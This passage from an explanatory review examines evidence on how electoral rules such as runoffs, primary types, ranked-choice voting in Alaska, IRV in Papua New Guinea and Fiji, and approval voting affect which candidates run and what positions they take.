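| Citizen-candidate models and strategic candidacy | Who runs | Fits well, since replacement accounts for much or nearly all of the change |
| Candidates who copy past winners | Who runs, if newcomers resemble earlier winners | Fits replacement, but nobody has tested the copying |
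| Ogren, Buisseret and Prato | Whom candidates court | Threatened members do shift their time toward their districts |

The models in the first row can still apply even if no politician changes her views, because a party can change its position by nominating somebody else. Cox's result would then describe the nominees that parties choose. This requires a party and primary voters who want to win more than they want a particular policy. Fowler and Fu cite research showing that both parties could win more seats with more moderate candidates, so parties evidently don't always choose nominees this way.

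Even if candidates' positions are fixed, a new voting rule can change who runs. If a citizen at 50 enters against candidates at 30 and 70 because a Condorcet method lets her win, policy moves by 20 points although nobody has changed position.

Changes of this kind take time because incumbents often stay for years. In the close districts that Lee and colleagues studied, the same person held the seat after the next election in 68 percent of cases. If that rate continued, about a third of the representatives would still hold their seats after three elections, or six years. Turnover is probably slower in safe districts.

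## What happened when real elections changed their rules

The ideal test would assign voting rules to places at random and compare the positions candidates then take, but no government does this. Few places change their rules, those that do usually have political reasons, and they often change several things at once. Losing candidates leave few records of their positions, so many studies of reforms measure something easier, such as who wins, how many people run or the tone of campaigns.

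### Italian towns on either side of a cutoff

Since 1993, Italians have elected their mayors directly. Towns with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants hold one round of plurality voting, and larger towns hold a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Towns just below and just above the cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at that point is probably caused by the voting rule. Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini compared 661 towns of 10,000 to 20,000 people over 2,027 mayoral terms in *Moderating Political Extremism* (2016).

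They expected runoffs to reduce the bargaining power of extremist parties. Suppose that on a left-right scale from 0 to 100, 15 voters are at 0, 35 at 30, 35 at 70 and 15 at 100, and each group has its own party. In a single-round election, the moderate left party loses 35 to 50 if it runs alone against an alliance of the two right-wing parties. It therefore needs the extreme left party, which can demand a joint program at, say, 20. The right faces the same problem, so policy swings between 20 and 80 as power changes hands. With a runoff, the moderate left party can run alone, reach the second round with 35 votes and then win over the extreme left voters, who prefer 30 to anything on the right. Policy then swings only between 30 and 70.

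Bordignon and colleagues could not observe the candidates' programs, so they used the tax on business property, which left-wing mayors set about 4 percent higher than right-wing ones, to measure these swings. Runoffs reduced the variance of a town's tax rate from one mayoral term to the next by about 61 percent, and the variance among towns of similar size by about 71 percent. Mayors stayed in office equally long on both sides of the cutoff, so less frequent changes of mayor don't explain the steadier taxes.

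Runoffs also increased the number of candidates by about 1.1 per election, or 29 percent. The number of candidates rose by 27 percent in the 33 towns that grew past the cutoff between two censuses and fell by 34 percent in the nine towns that shrank below it.

The most direct evidence of bargaining is that the Communist Refoundation party ran separately from the main center-left coalition more than twice as often under runoffs. This finding covers only about half of the elections, because in many towns parties run under local names that can't be matched to national ones.

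The tax results are less certain than the results on candidates. The average town has only four mayoral terms from which to calculate a variance, and the estimated effect over time ranges from about half to one and a half times the main figure, depending on the statistical method. The argument also applies only where moderate parties are larger than extremist ones and too far apart to join forces, as in Italy. Where extremists are larger, runoffs could strengthen them. Bordignon and colleagues did not study the long run, when an extremist party that keeps its own name and first-round audience might grow.

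The effect on the number of candidates may not hold everywhere. Brazil also uses runoffs only in its larger cities, and two studies of that cutoff disagree. One found more serious candidates under runoffs, and the other found no clear difference.

### Who may vote in a primary

Gerber and Morton (1998), in *Primary Election Systems and Representation*, asked whether American states that let more people vote in primaries elect more moderate representatives. Like Lee and colleagues, they used the voting scores of Americans for Democratic Action, here for House members elected from 1982 to 1990. They took each district's vote in the 1984 and 1988 presidential elections as a measure of its voters' views. Their basic estimates imply these gaps between Democrats and Republicans from districts with similar views:

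| Primary | Who can take part | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | People who registered with the party in advance | 53 |
| Semi-closed | Also independents or newly registered voters | 38 |
| Open | Anyone, but only in one party's primary | 48 |
| Blanket or nonpartisan | Anyone, with all candidates on one ballot | 35 |

This study does measure winners' positions, but it compares states with different rules and doesn't follow any state through a change, because hardly any state changed its primaries in those years. The last row of the table covers three states, Alaska, Louisiana and Washington, and the apparent effect of their rules falls by about half once the estimates account for region, runoffs and the type of election. Republicans from states with open primaries were slightly more conservative than those from states with closed ones, the opposite of what Gerber and Morton expected.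 With another common measure of voting records, only one type of primary made a statistically clear difference.

Later research casts doubt on the mechanism. *Alaska's New Electoral System* (Reilly, Lublin and Wright, 2023) cites a 2021 study by John Sides and others, which found that voters in open primaries are no more moderate than those in closed ones. Fowler and Fu's estimate that primaries account for about 1 percent of the gap between the parties in House votes also makes effects as large as those in the table unlikely.

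Washington began using top-two primaries in 2008, and California did in 2012. All the candidates compete on one ballot, and the two with the most votes reach the general election even if they belong to the same party. In a strongly Democratic district, two Democrats can then face each other in the general election, and the more moderate one can win with help from Republican voters.

Findings on whether this happens are mixed. Eric McGhee and Boris Shor found in 2017 that legislators' behavior had changed little and inconsistently. The evidence of moderation was stronger in California, but California had also redrawn its districts and changed its term limits at about the same time. Christian Grose concluded in 2020 that newly elected legislators were more moderate than the incumbents they replaced. Both findings can be true if the reform changes who wins but has little effect on how sitting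 legislators vote.

### Alaska since 2022

Alaska replaced its party primaries with an open primary, in which each voter picks one candidate and the top four advance. It also replaced plurality voting with IRV in the general election.

Reilly and colleagues count 22 candidates in the regular 2022 primary for Alaska's US House seat, up from seven in 2020, and 19 for the Senate, up from four. Part of the increase in the House race was probably due to the death of Don Young, who had held the seat since 1973. Candidates could reach the general election with a small share of the vote. In the four statewide races, the last candidate to qualify had between 2.2 and 10.1 percent. In races for the state legislature, the number of candidates rose only slightly, and almost everyone who entered the primary reached the general election.

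The clearest effect was on which candidates could get through the primary. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who had voted to convict Donald Trump at his impeachment trial, faced a Republican challenger endorsed by Trump. *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System*, which draws on a survey of voters, concludes that she would probably have lost a closed primary. Under the new rules both Republicans reached the general election, and she won.

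An Alaska state senate race comes closer to an experiment, because the same two Republicans ran against each other before and after the state adopted ranked-choice voting. Cathy Giessel, a moderate, lost the 2020 Republican primary to the more conservative Roger Holland. In 2022 she ran against him again and said she would campaign as someone who could work with both parties. The two won about the same number of first choices, but when the Democrat was eliminated, Giessel received far more of the Democrat's votes and won. The new rules probably explain much of the different result, though the state had also redrawn its legislative districts, which may have mattered.

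*Assessing Alaska's Top-4 Primary and Ranked Choice Voting Electoral Reform* (Wright, Reilly and Lublin, 2025) combined such rematches with a survey of candidates' positions and a study of coalitions in the legislature. After the reform, the slate became more varied and more extreme candidates ran, but the winners were more likely than before to be centrists willing to work with the other party. Candidates and winners can therefore move in opposite directions, so studying only one group can give a misleading picture of a reform's effects.

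The study covers one election to one legislature, and the reform was not the only change that year. The advocacy group Sightline notes that redistricting gave sitting legislators different voters and brought in many new members. It also says the open primary's effect on the legislature was to add a few more moderate Republicans. Some conservative candidates did well in conservative districts.

Alaska's legislators have cooperated across party lines since the reform. Members of the minority joined the majority to override a veto of education funding in 2025 and to pass an election bill in 2026, according to Sightline (2026). But the state already had a tradition of such cooperation. A coalition of Democrats, independents and Republicans controlled the state House between 2018 and 2022, so the new rules didn't create the practice, though they may have made it safer for Republicans to take part.

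Parties also adapted by running fewer candidates. After two Republicans lost to Mary Peltola in 2022, Nick Begich promised to leave the 2024 House race if he finished behind Nancy Dahlstrom, the other leading Republican, in the primary. He finished ahead, she withdrew, and he beat Peltola in November. IRV is supposed to make such withdrawals unnecessary, because votes for one Republican can pass to the other, but in the August 2022 special election too few did for a Republican to win. Models of strategic candidacy describe this kind of response, in which the set of candidates changes but their positions stay the same.

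Alaskans have voted on the system three times. They adopted it in 2020 with 50.55 percent of the vote. An attempt to repeal it in 2024 failed by 743 votes out of more than 321,000 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, 2024, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*). A second attempt failed by a wider margin in November 2026, with 53.52 percent against repeal in the unofficial count of November 13 (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

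The 2026 measure would also have repealed rules on disclosing the sources of campaign money, so the vote was not only about the voting system. Two people named Dan Sullivan were on that year's Senate ballot, one of them the Republican incumbent. Critics say a system in which little-known candidates can advance with few votes invites this sort of manipulation. The governor's race needed no transfers, since the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won 50.81 percent of first choices. Peltola, running against Senator Sullivan, had 49.84 percent in the same count.

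### How campaigns sound under ranked ballots

Supporters of IRV often argue that it makes campaigns more civil, because a candidate who needs second choices from a rival's supporters has a reason not to insult the rival. In a 2016 study, Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey asked voters in American cities with and without IRV about their local campaigns. Voters in the IRV cities were more satisfied with how candidates behaved and reported less mutual criticism. But the study measured only what voters noticed, and the cities that chose IRV may already have had friendlier politics.

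The think-tank researcher Williamson, in *Evaluating the Effects of the Top-Four System in Alaska*, judged the state's 2022 races more civil and more competitive. The special election was more mixed. Peltola ran a positive campaign and sought second-choice votes, while Begich and Sarah Palin attacked each other far more than her. Buisseret and Prato's model of a divided majority would largely predict this, since the two Republicans were competing for the same first-choice votes.

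Candidates under IRV also form open alliances. In New York City's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other and asked their supporters to rank both. Mamdani led Andrew Cuomo by about 44 to 36 percent in first choices and won the final count by 56 to 44. He would also have won a plurality count of those ballots, so the rule's visible effect was on the campaign. Under plurality voting, Lander could have helped Mamdani in this way only by urging people not to vote for Lander. In Australia, which has used IRV for a century, parties regularly trade recommendations about lower rankings, and some of these exchanges support lasting coalitions.

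Candidates can form alliances or campaign politely without changing their policies. Evidence about tone is therefore relevant to whom candidates court, but it is weak evidence of the positions they take.

### Divided societies

The oldest dispute about IRV's effect on candidates concerns countries divided by ethnicity or religion. The political scientist Donald Horowitz argued in the 1980s that ranked ballots could reward politicians who seek second or later choices from voters in other groups. Benjamin Reilly, who also studied Alaska, developed the argument with evidence from Papua New Guinea.

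Papua New Guinea used IRV in its 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections, while under Australian administration. After independence in 1975 it switched to plurality voting. Reilly found that under IRV, candidates with a secure base in their own clan often campaigned for second preferences among others. Under plurality voting, he argued, they had more reason to mobilize their own clan and keep rivals' supporters from voting. The number of candidates rose, many winners had less than a fifth of the vote, and elections became more violent. The country later returned to ranked ballots, with voters ranking three candidates, and first used them in a general election in 2007.

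The switch from IRV to plurality and back makes this an unusually good case, but other things changed each time the rule did. The first switch came with the end of colonial government, when the stakes of winning a seat also rose. The 2007 election, held under IRV again, was calmer than the one in 2002, but the government had also sent many more police and soldiers to the Highlands. Violence was severe again in 2017 and 2022 under the same ranked ballots. Most of the evidence is also about campaigning and violence, and little of it is about policy.

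Fiji adopted IRV in its 1997 constitution, partly on Horowitz's advice, to encourage cooperation between indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. In the first election under IRV, in 1999, an alliance of moderate parties from both communities lost badly. The Labour Party, whose support was mainly Indo-Fijian, won 37 of the 71 seats, and a coup removed its government a year later. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman concluded that IRV had not favored moderates and that there was no theoretical reason to expect it to.

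Their theoretical argument is a version of the center squeeze. Suppose a district's larger group splits its votes between a hardliner with 42% of the total and a moderate with 38%, while a minority group's candidate has 20%. The minority candidate is eliminated, those votes pass to the moderate, and the moderate wins by 58 to 42. Now suppose the hardliner has 34%, the moderate 29% and the minority candidate 37%. The moderate is eliminated first, those votes pass to the hardliner, and the hardliner wins by 63 to 37, although the moderate would have beaten either rival head to head. IRV therefore works better for moderates where the other groups are small, as in many districts of Papua New Guinea, than where two large groups face each other, as in Fiji.

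Horowitz replied that Fiji had not given the idea a fair test. In 46 of the 71 seats, all the voters belonged to one community, so candidates there had nothing to gain from appealing to the other. Both main alliances in 1999 included parties from both communities, which suggests the rule encouraged cooperation among leaders. But most voters accepted their party's ready-made ranking, and party leaders could use those rankings to hurt a close competitor. Neither side can show what would have happened with more mixed seats. Fiji abandoned IRV after another coup in 2006.

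Northern Ireland elects its Assembly by STV. Until 2017 each district had six seats, so a candidate needed only about a seventh of the votes and could win without any support from the other community. Most lower preferences stay within the unionist or the nationalist bloc. In 1998 the more moderate party in each bloc finished ahead, but by 2003 the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin had overtaken their moderate rivals.

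Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that the two parties had won with more moderate policies than before, while keeping their reputations as the toughest defenders of their communities. The parties formed a government together in 2007. This is one of the few cases here in which parties clearly changed position, but the voting rule had stayed the same, and the peace agreement's guarantee of shared power gave them another strong reason to moderate.

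### Larger districts

Comparisons between countries offer more cases but make it harder to account for other differences. Calvo and Hellwig used data from 13 parliamentary democracies to test Cox's prediction about larger districts. They assumed that voters care about a party's expected seats as well as its policies, and calculated which positions would be best for parties as voters gave seats more weight.

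A study of 13 countries calculated parties' best positions and found that electoral rules pull a party toward the center only if they favor it with extra seats, as plurality voting usually does for large parties. Smaller parties lose votes under such rules and do better farther from the center. A rule that favors large parties can therefore draw the main parties together and push the small ones away, and an average over all parties may hide both effects. The calculations did not require any of the countries to change its rule.

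Studies disagree about whether parties take more extreme positions under proportional systems. Ezrow (2008), in *Parties' Policy Programmes and the Dog that Didn't Bark*, examined the average distance of parties from the center in 15 party systems and found no evidence that proportional systems promote extreme positions. Dow (2011) used surveys from 31 democracies and found that parties are more widely spread under more proportional systems, even when highly majoritarian countries such as the United Kingdom are left out. Dow's sample is larger, but countries with deep divisions may be more likely to choose proportional representation. Comparing countries at one time can't show whether the voting system or those divisions caused the wider spread.

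In German elections, each voter casts one vote for a local candidate under plurality voting and another for a party list. *Centripetal and centrifugal incentives in mixed-member proportional systems* uses German survey data to estimate how voters respond to policy and to a party's general appeal, and then simulates the parties' choices. Parties with a large advantage in general appeal gain by moving toward the center, while other parties gain by moving away from it. Overall, the incentive to move away is stronger, so a party may have to choose between the position that suits its local candidates and the one that suits its list.

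### Laboratory elections and untried rules

Experimenters can assign voting rules at random, but few laboratory studies have done so to compare candidates' positions. In experiments by Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook in the 1980s, subjects playing two competing candidates usually moved close to the median voter, even when they knew little about voters' preferences. Gerber and Morton report that in a 1993 experiment by Morton, candidates who cared about policy and were unsure of the outcome kept their positions apart, as Calvert's theory predicts. These experiments varied what candidates knew or wanted rather than the voting rule, and with two candidates the choice among standard rules would have made no difference.

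Approval voting has a short record in public elections. Fargo, North Dakota, first used it in 2020 and St. Louis in 2021. Durning, who works for Sightline and favors IRV, reviewed their first three elections in 2022 and found almost no research on them. He estimated that between 50 and 90 percent of ballots named only one candidate. The winners were mostly incumbents or others who would probably have won anyway. Voters polled in Fargo thought the 2022 campaign was more negative than usual.

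Several candidates in Fargo told supporters to vote only for them, and the mayor said a single vote "has more power". If most voters follow such advice, candidates face nearly the same incentives as under plurality voting. But these cities have held so few elections, with established politicians running, that they don't really test Myerson and Weber's prediction that a candidate at the median would win. Fargo can't provide more evidence, because North Dakota banned approval voting in 2025.

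Condorcet methods have an even shorter record. Marquette, Michigan, used one in the 1920s called Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores and never removes a Condorcet winner. Private organizations such as the Debian software project also use Condorcet methods for internal votes. No country or American state appears to have elected a legislature or a chief executive with one.
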